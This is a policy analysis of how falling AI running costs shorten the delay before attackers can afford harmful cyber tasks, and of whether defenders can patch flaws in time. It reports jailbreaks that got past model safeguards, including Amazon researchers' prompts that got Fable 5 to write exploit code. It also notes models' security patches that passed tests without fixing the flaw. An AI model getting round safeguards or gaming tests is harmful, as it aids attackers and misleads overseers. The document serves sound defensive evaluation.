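The fall on Zero Energy could come from lower prices, lower token use or both. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives the new model's prices as $8 per million tokens of input, $0.40 of cached input and $40 of output. Fresh input and output are therefore 20% cheaper than with GPT-6 Astra, but cached input is 60% cheaper. The share of the 2.55-fold fall that the price cut explains depends on the mix of tokens:

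| Mix of tokens in both models' runs | Fall due to price | Fall due to token use |
|---|---|---|
| No cached input | 1.25-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 70% cached, 20% fresh input, 10% output | 1.3-fold | 1.95-fold |
| 95% cached, 4% fresh input, 1% output | 1.7-fold | 1.5-fold |
| All cached input | 2.5-fold | None to speak of |

The third row is probably closest to a long agent run, and on that mix the two causes contributed about equally. But AISI ran its tests before OpenAI launched the model, so it may have priced both models at GPT-6 Astra's rates. If so, the whole fall came from lower token use. A count of each type of token would show how much each cause contributed.

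Other tests suggest that token use did fall. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Lower prices alone would have cut the cost by at most 2.5-fold, so the new model must also have used fewer tokens or a cheaper mix of them. In *OpenAI may be in cost control mode*, the blogger micjm (2026) compared models doing the same real work and also found that the GPT-6.2 models used fewer output and reasoning tokens per task.

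micjm thinks OpenAI tuned the models to save money. If so, part of the fall may be a one-off, because a developer can't keep removing reasoning from a model without eventually making it worse at hard tasks. This is another reason not to project the 96-fold rate forwards.

People running stolen weights don't pay OpenAI's prices, so a cut in those prices saves them nothing. But a model that needs half as many tokens roughly halves their costs too.

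### When the delay is zero

At $168, the delay is zero for almost anyone who would attempt such an attack, including the lone attacker with $1,000 at RAND's lowest level. A criminal who attacks many networks for small returns would still have to wait, for about nine months at the central rate if they expected to make $50 from each. But companies with networks as well defended as Zero Energy's are usually worth far more than that to an attacker.

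Nearly all of the limits on access therefore come from access rules and safeguards. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber help and extra vetting for people who want broader access. Only approved security users can use a more permissive version, through a programme called Daybreak, and OpenAI still monitors their use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) notes that the safeguards may also hinder some legitimate security testing. OpenAI lowered the price and tightened access on the same day, so an evaluator who tracked only the price would have concluded that the attack had become easier for everyone.

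Getting round safeguards takes skilled labour, which an evaluator can count among the actor's other expenses. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a general method of getting round its safeguards, after six hours of work. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, that work would cost $600, so the first attack would cost $768 and each later one $168. Someone with $500 couldn't pay for the jailbreak, however cheap tokens became. But if someone else published it, that person could afford the attack the same day.

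The six-hour figure is probably too low for current models. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, though AISI couldn't verify the final version of the safeguards. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator shouldn't expect the figure to fall at the rate r, because it depends on when someone finds a weakness and how quickly the developer fixes it.

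### Signs that an estimate has failed

An evaluator can decide in advance what would show that an estimate is wrong. In the worked case, the cost per success should follow one of these paths:

| Time since launch | 3-fold | 5-fold | 30-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $15,200 | $13,400 | $8,500 |
| 6 months | $11,500 | $8,900 | $3,700 |
| 12 months | $6,700 | $4,000 | $700 |

If a new test gives a cost below the figure in the last column, the price is falling faster than even the fast case, and the evaluator should recalculate using the new cost as C. The delay then runs from the date of the new test.

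A sudden price cut is the easiest warning to notice. On 22 September, OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, at half the price of their predecessors or less (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). A week later, GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matched GPT-6 Astra at less than a quarter of the cost per task. If a harmful task got cheaper by the same proportion, the $20,000 in the worked case would fall to about $4,400 within a month of launch. With costs falling 5-fold a year, the delay would drop from 2.3 years to 1.4.

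The evaluator should then run the actual harmful task on the cheaper model. A rise in list prices needs less attention. When GPT-6 Astra launched, its tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but users could still get anything Sol could do at the old price for as long as OpenAI kept selling it.

When a new open-weight model is released, the evaluator should run the same test, comparing the model's cost per success with B. The result may matter more in this case, because nobody can withdraw the weights or raise their price afterwards.

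The third sign is a jump in the success rate, which can lower the cost per success even if prices don't change. According to Yellow, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones doubled between two versions, with the same limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. If attempts cost the same for both versions, the doubling halves the cost per success and, at the central rate, shortens the delay by about five months. Each version had only ten attempts, so it would be worth running more before changing the estimate.

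A model's higher prices can also offset part of the saving from its higher success rate. On the easy challenges in Irregular's tests of real systems, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol at most 17%. If both used the same number of tokens per attempt, the higher success rate would cut the cost per success 3.7-fold, but GPT-6 Astra's higher prices would reduce that to 1.5-fold. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were also substantially cheaper at equal token prices, so the real saving was probably larger.

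The largest jumps occur when earlier models never succeeded at a task. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, so the formula had no value for C in August. An evaluator could have reported only that the capability had not appeared at the budgets tested, but a month later it was available for $429.

Attacks by people the estimate was supposed to exclude are the last and worst sign. In November, the NCSC reported that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September, which it attributed partly to cheap open models. These attacks show that cost no longer keeps criminals from running AI agents against poorly defended networks, so an estimate that still gives a delay for that kind of attack is out of date. The agency says the attacks have so far exploited only familiar weaknesses, so they don't show that criminals can do what the models did on Zero Energy.

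## Checking whether defenders can use the delay

A cost barrier holds off attacks only until the price falls, so any lasting benefit depends on what defenders do before then. In software security, defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix and get users to install it. Evidence from 2026 shows that AI models have made finding flaws much faster but that fixing them has not kept up. A delay of a few months can therefore end before most users are any safer.

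### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this time an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which we know what misusers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. She agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release new pathogens, that some people would try, and that society can't yet reliably stop them. But she rejects the usual conclusion, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang state most clearly, that governments must indefinitely keep such models from spreading. The three propose tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building safeguards into the models.

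Toner thinks this fails in the long run because it aims at a fixed capability. More people can afford a given capability each year, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, and a rule about it has to cover all of them, whereas a rule about the frontier covers only the few organisations that can afford the largest training runs. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, so that controls became more invasive and less effective. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

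Toner also criticises people who oppose these controls without proposing an alternative, because the danger remains. She proposes using the buffer to strengthen defences, and much of that work needs no AI. Governments could help infrastructure operators rework their security. They could also plan for recovery from large cyberattacks, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. She offers these as illustrations, since she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

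Developers can make the buffer end later by keeping the strongest models private for a while, and evaluators can make it start earlier by forecasting a capability clearly before it spreads. A high running cost can help evaluators, because a well-funded test may reveal an attack while few people can afford to run it.

Toner gives two reasons why this approach might not work. The buffer could be too short, for instance if a new technique suddenly made already public models much better at hacking. The defensive work could also be too hard, and she thinks it would probably fail if several new threats arrived within a few years. She still prefers this approach to trying to restrict access permanently.

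In biology, much of the buffer may already be gone. When Toner wrote, she thought the buffer had begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. By August 2025, an open-weight model did nearly as well as OpenAI's best closed model on questions about laboratory work. Defenders' remaining opportunities are mostly at later steps, such as DNA screening, where Sytsma also advised governments to spend the time they gain.

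### Measures for a capability that has spread

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a way to look for such steps. They divide the path to harm into five stages: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation means acting on the last three stages while taking the first two as given. Their main example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends emails tailored to particular employees to get into a company's systems:

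| Kind of measure | What it reduces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Harmful use | Make employees' names and contact details harder to find |
| Defence | The chance that the use succeeds | Train employees to recognise the emails |
| Remedy | The damage after it succeeds | Keep some false documents on the company's servers to mislead whoever buys the stolen files |

Avoidance and defence measures can also make a cost barrier last longer. If an avoidance measure uses up half of an attacker's budget, or a defence stops half of all attempts, the delay grows by about five months when prices fall 5-fold a year. Remedies don't change the delay, but they reduce the harm from misjudging it.

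Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. They also explain that people may not act on a known risk because those who understand it don't reach those who have to respond, institutions lack the money or skill, or countries fail to coordinate. Society took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. A delay of months leaves defenders little time to overcome such failures.

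### The access and performance effects

The hope that defenders can do better than this rests partly on their having better models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the performance of a model as a function of the money spent on training it:

**performance = f(investment)**

Over time, better chips and algorithms increase the performance that each level of spending buys, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys a better model, so the largest spenders tend to stay ahead, as Choussat also argued.

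Those spenders could use their stronger models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues identify two limits to this advantage. If a skill reaches a ceiling, the followers catch up, although the leaders can still run more copies of their models. Attackers may also have the advantage in some fields, however large the gap between models. For example, even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

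That argument is about the cost of training. The access effect can be more abrupt for running costs, because releasing an open-weight model removes the training cost for everyone at once. The performance effect still partly applies, since a rich defender can afford more searches as prices fall, but the extra searches are useful only if someone can repair what they find.

### Seven months of Project Glasswing

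Anthropic began a large practical test of this idea on 7 April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and open-source projects access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. It also scans open-source software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers, the people who look after each project. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes gave these totals on 2 November:

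| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fix released | 629 |

The reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, some of which may be false alarms.

The security company VulnCheck counts fewer fixes, with 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the figure of 629 covers every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while 217 covers only entries with the status "fixed". The share of reported flaws with a fix is therefore 12% on the broader measure and 4% on the narrower one.

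The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because fixes seem to be recorded late in the ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 15 new fixes in the ledger between early September and November. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted in September that the dashboard showed 421 fixes, so its count rose by 208 over the same period.

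Even on the better measure, the backlog is growing. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, of which 97 had a fix. The number reported but not fixed has since grown from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At the autumn's pace of about 26 fixes a week, clearing the backlog would take more than three years, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

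Some of the backlog doesn't matter much. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were low severity. Garrity found that, of the flaws both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and maintainers only 51.3%. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its harsh tone, but the workload it describes is real.

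Companies with their own security staff seem to have done much better. Techzine reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 during testing, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic said in its first update on the project that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches. The ledger leaves out what partners fix in their own products, so it understates what Glasswing has achieved.

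The difference is mostly a matter of skilled labour. In October, Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said the company had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, had reviewed only about 6,000, and remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity". Sending unreviewed reports to maintainers avoids that bottleneck but leaves the checking to them.

AI models might eventually do the repairs too. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious, complex flaws. The models rarely closed every known route of attack without changing how the software behaved. They often blocked only some of the routes or added checks that passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw. Newer models may do better, but in mid-2026 a security patch still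 needed an engineer who knew the code.

### From discovery to an installed fix

To see whether a defence fits into a delay, an evaluator can subtract the time each step takes:

**time to spare = delay − (time to find and confirm + time to write a fix + time to install it)**

Installation alone can use up most of a short delay. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days to patch others. The credit-rating agency Moody's counted from public disclosure, so these times leave out everything before it. Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones on cyber tasks after four to seven months. If half of all users are to be safe by then, this much time remains for the earlier steps:

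| Type of flaw | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be exploited | 35 days | 126 days |
| Other | 15 days | 106 days |

The earlier steps have usually taken longer than the four-month column allows. By 2 November, a little over five months after 22 May, the total number of released fixes in Anthropic's programme had reached 629. Even if all of them were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May, only 39% of those flaws would have had a fix, and users would still have had to install it. Some of those reports may since have been withdrawn, which would raise the percentage, but the open-weight lag was probably still too short for most of these flaws to be fixed.

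A longer delay, such as the 2.3 years in the earlier worked case, would leave time to spend a year writing a fix and several months installing it. Poireault reports that Moody's thinks high computing costs and restricted access currently limit large-scale autonomous attacks, but expects both limits to be temporary.

Moody's used data from February 2026 on flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so repair times may have changed since. Other evidence suggests that repair is getting slower. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which the median organisation had about 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier and the mean time to resolve them fully rose from 32 to 43 days. Moody's Ratings (2026) names telecommunications and education among the slower sectors, and finds more cyber incidents in sectors that leave exploited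 flaws open for over 45 days.

Attackers move faster. The security company Rapid7 found that they exploited high-severity flaws within three days of disclosure on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked, so most of this speed probably doesn't depend on AI. The 71% figure in the title of Pogorelec (2026), *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, also comes from Rapid7's data. Both figures cover only flaws that attackers exploited, and most flaws are never exploited.

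When defenders use the delay to fix a flaw, attackers can learn where it is from the published fix. The smart-contract studies suggest that exploiting a known flaw can cost a few dollars, while finding one costs over a thousand. Fixing a flaw that only an expensive model could find may therefore make it more dangerous for a few months, until users install the patch. Products that update themselves, as Firefox does by default, largely avoid this problem.

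### What the search costs a defender

The running costs that keep attackers from using a capability also apply to defenders, who have to search more times. Suppose a program contains 20 flaws, a full search costs $10,000, and each search has a 50% chance of finding any given flaw. An attacker who pays for one search finds ten flaws on average and needs only one. A defender who wants to be 95% sure of finding all 20 has to pay for nine searches, or $90,000. Cheaper tokens reduce both bills but leave the defender paying nine times as much as the attacker.

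However, defenders can share the cost. If 1,000 companies that use the program split the bill, each pays $90. The example also assumes that searches are independent. In practice, all nine searches might miss a flaw that the model is bad at recognising, but an attacker with the same model would probably miss it too.

Defenders who can't share costs have to wait for prices to fall. If a volunteer project has $500 and a proper search of its code costs $20,000, it has to wait as long as a misuser with the same budget and the same bill. The delay gives such a project a head start only if someone else pays for the search.

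Anthropic now offers regular free scans by its strongest models to open-source projects that many people depend on, according to its *OSS Scanner*. The scans are meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and Anthropic acknowledges that many can't. The projects with the fewest people to make repairs are therefore the least likely to benefit. Anthropic also reorganised its access for defenders into three tiers in October, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

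Falling prices may also help attackers more than defenders. If finding a flaw costs $100 in tokens and repairing it takes an engineer ten hours at $100 an hour, the defender pays $1,100. A tenfold fall in token prices would save the defender 8%. An attacker whose main expense is the search, as in the smart-contract study, would save almost 90%.

### Whether the delay favours defence

The argument that the delay helps defenders is strongest for a well-staffed company that controls its own updates. It can search its code with a model attackers don't yet have, fix the flaws it finds and deliver the patches to every user. Attackers who later get the same model will then find fewer flaws. Mozilla's results fit this description. Defenders also don't have to fix everything at once. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, report that real attacks concentrate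 on a small, high-impact subset of flaws, so fixing those first removes much of the danger.

Careful checking can help smaller projects too. Cornelißen runs a scanning service that verifies every flaw before reporting it and includes a way to reproduce it. The service has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The programme is small and these are its own figures, but the contrast with Anthropic's 12% suggests that fewer, well-checked reports may lead to quicker repairs.

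The argument that defenders lose is strongest for software with few maintainers and many users who are slow to install fixes. The model produces reports faster than the maintainers can handle them, each published fix alerts attackers to the flaw, and half of the users are still exposed three months later. Hospitals, schools and small utilities often depend on software like this. Moody's also expects smaller companies to become worthwhile targets as AI makes attacks cheaper.

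The 2026 evidence suggests that a delay of four to seven months helps the first group substantially and the second only a little. An evaluator who counts a delay as a benefit should therefore name the defenders, check that they have access to a suitable model, and find out how long their last comparable repair took to reach most users. If it took nine months, a similar repair would protect few of those users by the end of a six-month delay.

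For the second group, having more people to make repairs could help as much as having more time. At about 26 fixes a week, Anthropic's open-source programme would produce about 680 fixes in six months. Extending the delay by a month would add about 110 fixes, while doubling the maintainers' capacity for the same six months would add about 680.

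## Deciding when to release a model

High running costs are a better reason to release a closed model than to publish a model's weights. The developer of a closed model can narrow access, monitor customers or withdraw the model, so today's price may protect people for a while. Nobody can recall published weights, so any protection depends on how low the cost of running the model will fall while copies circulate.

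### Closed and open release

For a closed model, the cost barrier only has to last until the developer next checks it and acts on the result. In the earlier example, an actor with $500 would need 2.3 years to afford a $20,000 task if prices fell 5-fold a year, and 1.1 years if they fell 30-fold. A developer that repeated the test every three months would have at least four chances to notice prices falling quickly before that actor could afford the task.

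The developer also has to be willing to tighten access, which can mean losing customers to rivals. Theft of the weights would turn a closed release into an open one, so if theft seems likely, an evaluator should judge the model partly as if its weights were already public.

A misuser can keep a copy of open weights until running them becomes affordable. Meanwhile, chips improve, and anyone can write better agent software for the model, compress it or distil it into a smaller one. The OpenRouter data showed that the list price of an individual model hardly falls, so one set of weights might stay expensive for longer than the market trend implies. But it is safer to assume that costs will fall at the market rate, because a single cheap model derived from those weights could make their capabilities affordable.

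Other developers' models limit how much harm one release can add. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would put an attack within an individual's reach in 12 months, and that a rival's open model would do the same in 18. Publishing would then give attackers six extra months. But developers can use this argument to excuse almost any release, since each can point to the other, and publishing may itself help the rival catch up. The argument is much more convincing when the rival's model is already out.

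The choice also depends on how long defenders need to finish their repairs:

| Estimate for the actor of most concern | Closed model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can already afford the harmful task | Release only if the safeguards are enough on their own | Withhold, unless existing open models do the task as cheaply |
| Delay is shorter than the repair | Give defenders access first | Withhold until most users have the repair |
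| Delay is longer than the repair | Release, with a date for the next test | Release if the repair will still work when the task is cheap |

The last row is hard to satisfy for biological advice, because no software update can fix people's vulnerability to a pathogen.

### Testing at a future budget

An evaluator can test for next year's misuse now by spending more. If prices fall r-fold a year, the amount an actor can pay for a success will buy r^H times as much in H years:

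**testing budget per task = actor's budget × r^H**

For an actor with $500, a horizon of one year and a 10-fold annual fall, the testing budget is $5,000 per task. If the model can do the harmful task for less than that today, the actor will probably be able to afford it within a year. Other rates and horizons give very different budgets for the same actor:

| Fall in price per year | Six months | One year | Two years |
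|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $870 | $1,500 | $4,500 |
| 5-fold | $1,120 | $2,500 | $12,500 |
| 10-fold | $1,580 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| 30-fold | $2,740 | $15,000 | $450,000 |

For a closed model, H can be the time until the next test plus the time the developer needs to react. For open weights, H should be as long as people are likely to keep using copies. At the fast rate, an H of two years requires spending $450,000 per task, which few evaluators could afford. When the test is too expensive to run, a developer considering open weights should assume that the actor will eventually gain every capability the model has, however much it costs to use now.

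The $5,000 is a price per success, so it includes the cost of failed runs. A model that succeeds in one of every ten $500 runs also costs $5,000 per success, and a few failed runs wouldn't rule out that success rate. An evaluator would need 29 failed runs, costing $14,500, to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in ten. In general, ruling out a given price per success takes about three times that amount in testing, as long as each run costs much less than that price.

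Testing a model on 100 tasks at about $15,000 each would cost $1.5 million, and developers now release several models a year. Ben Cottier described this problem in a short talk in May 2025, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. Reasoning models do better the more an evaluator spends on them, so thorough and timely testing costs perhaps millions of dollars a year. But the same capability soon becomes much cheaper to use. If nobody pays for the expensive tests, people may not foresee large, imminent effects.

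Some evaluations cost far less than this. Judging by the medians, AISI's 23 successful runs on Zero Energy used roughly $7,000 of tokens, which is probably small compared with the cost of the range, which took five months to build. Evaluators can also start every task on a small budget and spend more only where the model is still making progress. Developers can help by providing computing. In June 2026, Anthropic promised US government testers a "significant compute allocation", although relying on a developer's computing could make a tester less independent.

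Failing a test with a $5,000 budget is weaker evidence than passing it, because next year's $500 run will use a different model, which may be able to do things that today's model can't do at any price. AISI's compute findings suggest increasing the budget only until the model stops improving, and after that the only remedy is to repeat the test on newer models.

### The release choices of 2026

In 2026, the leading US developers limited dangerous capabilities mainly by choosing who could use them. The table gives prices per million tokens of input and output:

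| Date | Model | Price | Who had access | Stated reason for limits | Time to wider release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | $25 / $125 | Project Glasswing partners and over 40 other organisations | Large increase in capabilities, with cyber misuse the main worry | Nine weeks, as Fable 5 with safeguards |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | None announced | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | A model that refuses less needs stronger checks on its users | No date set |
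| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | Everyone, with risky requests sent to a weaker model | Misuse in cybersecurity and biology | None, but suspended from 12 June to 1 July |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | $10 / $50 | Glasswing partners | The same | Still limited to vetted users |
| July | Kimi K3 | $15 for output | Everyone | No limits | Planned gap of about 11 days before the weights |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | A few organisations, then everyone, with advanced cyber tasks refused | "Critical" cyber rating | Days for the public version, weeks for fewer refusals through Daybreak |
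| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Everyone, with safeguards | Cyberattacks and biological weapons | None |

Anthropic had discussed the running cost of Mythos before April, in drafts of its announcement that a configuration error exposed in March. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that the drafts described the model as expensive to run and not ready for general release. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes passages in which Anthropic wrote that the model was "very expensive for us to serve" and that it wanted to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". Anthropic called the documents early drafts.

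The drafts present cost as a problem for Anthropic and its customers, not as protection against misuse. Their plan for limiting misuse was to give defenders early access. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of its "large increase in capabilities", according to the system card published with the model. Cost came up again in June, when Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gave a shortage of computing as the reason for limiting how long subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra charge. OpenAI's launch announcements for GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra gave only security reasons for their limits.

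Output tokens from Anthropic's strongest class of model cost $125 per million in April, $50 in June and $40 in November, a 3.1-fold fall in seven months. At the central rate of 5-fold a year, the price would have fallen about 2.6-fold. The newer models are also more capable, so the price of what Mythos Preview could do in April has probably fallen further.

Restricting Mythos Preview kept that model from the public, but about two weeks later, in late April, OpenAI put a close rival, GPT-5.5, on general sale. It was priced at $5 for input and $30 for output, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.5*. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that security testing had found it nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI's experts found a general way past GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, and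 anyone who got past them would have paid less than a quarter as much per output token as a Glasswing partner using Mythos Preview.

GPT-5.5-Cyber, which followed in May, was hardly more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained it mainly to refuse less. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 could not get a working exploit for a published flaw, but verified defenders could get one to test in their own systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber would also run the exploit against a live target for authorised testers. OpenAI expected to widen access as it got better at checking who its users were and whether they had permission to test their targets.

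GPT-6 Astra followed the same pattern in September. At launch, OpenAI let the public use it to review code and write patches, but the model refused to write exploits that prove a flaw is real. OpenAI planned to offer less restrictive access later through Daybreak. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) notes that Google also reserves a more permissive cyber model for vetted defenders. The version a company can buy off the shelf is therefore deliberately less capable than its developer's best.

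Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given the public its strongest cyber capabilities without safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that model is still only for vetted organisations, though security teams and life scientists can now apply. But these restrictions don't apply to other developers' models. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber ranges four and a half months after Mythos 5 came out, and it refused nothing. For capabilities at the level of those tests, the restrictions on Mythos 5 gave defenders about four and a half months.

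### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A closed model can quickly become unavailable, as Anthropic describes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 12 June 2026, three days after launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality as people used them.

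The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

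If Anthropic is right, the withdrawal kept almost nothing from attackers, who could have used one of the other models. But it took Mythos 5 away from the defenders in Project Glasswing. The government let some US organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the withdrawal according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

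A developer could learn from this to compare a jailbreak with the cheapest alternative before withdrawing anything. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much more they let an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much human effort they need, and how easily others could find them. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. A jailbreak that let anyone use Fable 5 to take over a company network for $200 would score much higher.

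Fable 5's safeguards seem to have been expensive to get round. Before the launch, Anthropic offered outsiders a bounty for a universal jailbreak, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, that is over $100,000 of work. However, AISI made progress towards one in a brief test, so the cost may be lower for the best experts. If someone publishes a working jailbreak, the developer's ability to repair or withdraw a closed model becomes essential.

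### Thirty days of government access

An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could examine the strongest models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

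Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match closed ones on cyber tasks. The thirty days before release add about a month to that lag. If officials immediately shared what they learned with defenders, defenders would have five to eight months before an open-weight model caught up.

A month is long enough to measure a capability. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy, so 12 runs would take about three weeks one after another, or a few days in parallel. A month is too short for most repairs, since organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting. A month also makes little difference to the price of a harmful task, which falls by about 12% in 30 days at the central rate and 24% at the fast rate.

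The government might also keep what it learns to itself. Intelligence agencies collect undisclosed software flaws for their own operations. *Cut Off*, Leicht's spring 2026 essay on access to frontier AI, suggests that they would like to know which of those flaws a new model is about to reveal, so they could use them first. Early access would then help American intelligence agencies more than defenders such as hospitals. A framework meant to help defenders should therefore specify how quickly officials must pass on the flaws they find.

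### Rules that outlast the cost barrier

In early 2025, after OpenAI had announced o3 but before it released the model, AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *The Politics of Inference Scaling* that the move to heavy inference would help prevent misuse in the short term. Many of the people feared as misusers are malicious but have little money, and would use a cheap local model but not pay for serious computing. If the best results need a large cluster, these people have to go through one of a few big services, which work hard to stop jailbreaks, respond to regulation and lawsuits, and have strong commercial reasons not to help criminals.

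Leicht warned that this relief could produce bad laws, because opponents of regulation could cite it as a reason to leave misuse out of the bills legislators were writing. A state might broadly exempt open-source models from a law meant to deal with risks several years away. Leicht thought the legislature would be unlikely to keep up when costs fell far enough for people to run dangerous models on their own. He considered this a practical danger because a well-organised coalition against such rules already existed and had helped defeat SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill.

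Later evidence supports him on the speed of the change. Within about 18 months of the essay, someone could download an open-weight model that completed a simulated attack on a small company network, though only once in ten attempts. Legislators could avoid the trap by tying an exemption to measured cost. If a law exempted open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities cost more than $10,000 per success, a model just above that limit would cost about $400 per success after two years at the central rate. The exemption would therefore have to expire unless new tests supported it. Its expiry could affect only future releases, because nobody could recall weights already published under it.

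Leicht also warned about surveillance. When only large clusters can produce the best answers, a government that controls the clusters can decide who gets those answers, and one that controls the chips can decide who builds a cluster. Such control is tempting because it might prevent misuse for a time. Leicht expected costs to fall and users to find ways around the controls, but governments rarely give up surveillance powers. People who worry about state control of ordinary civilian uses of AI therefore need to be most watchful while the security argument is strongest.

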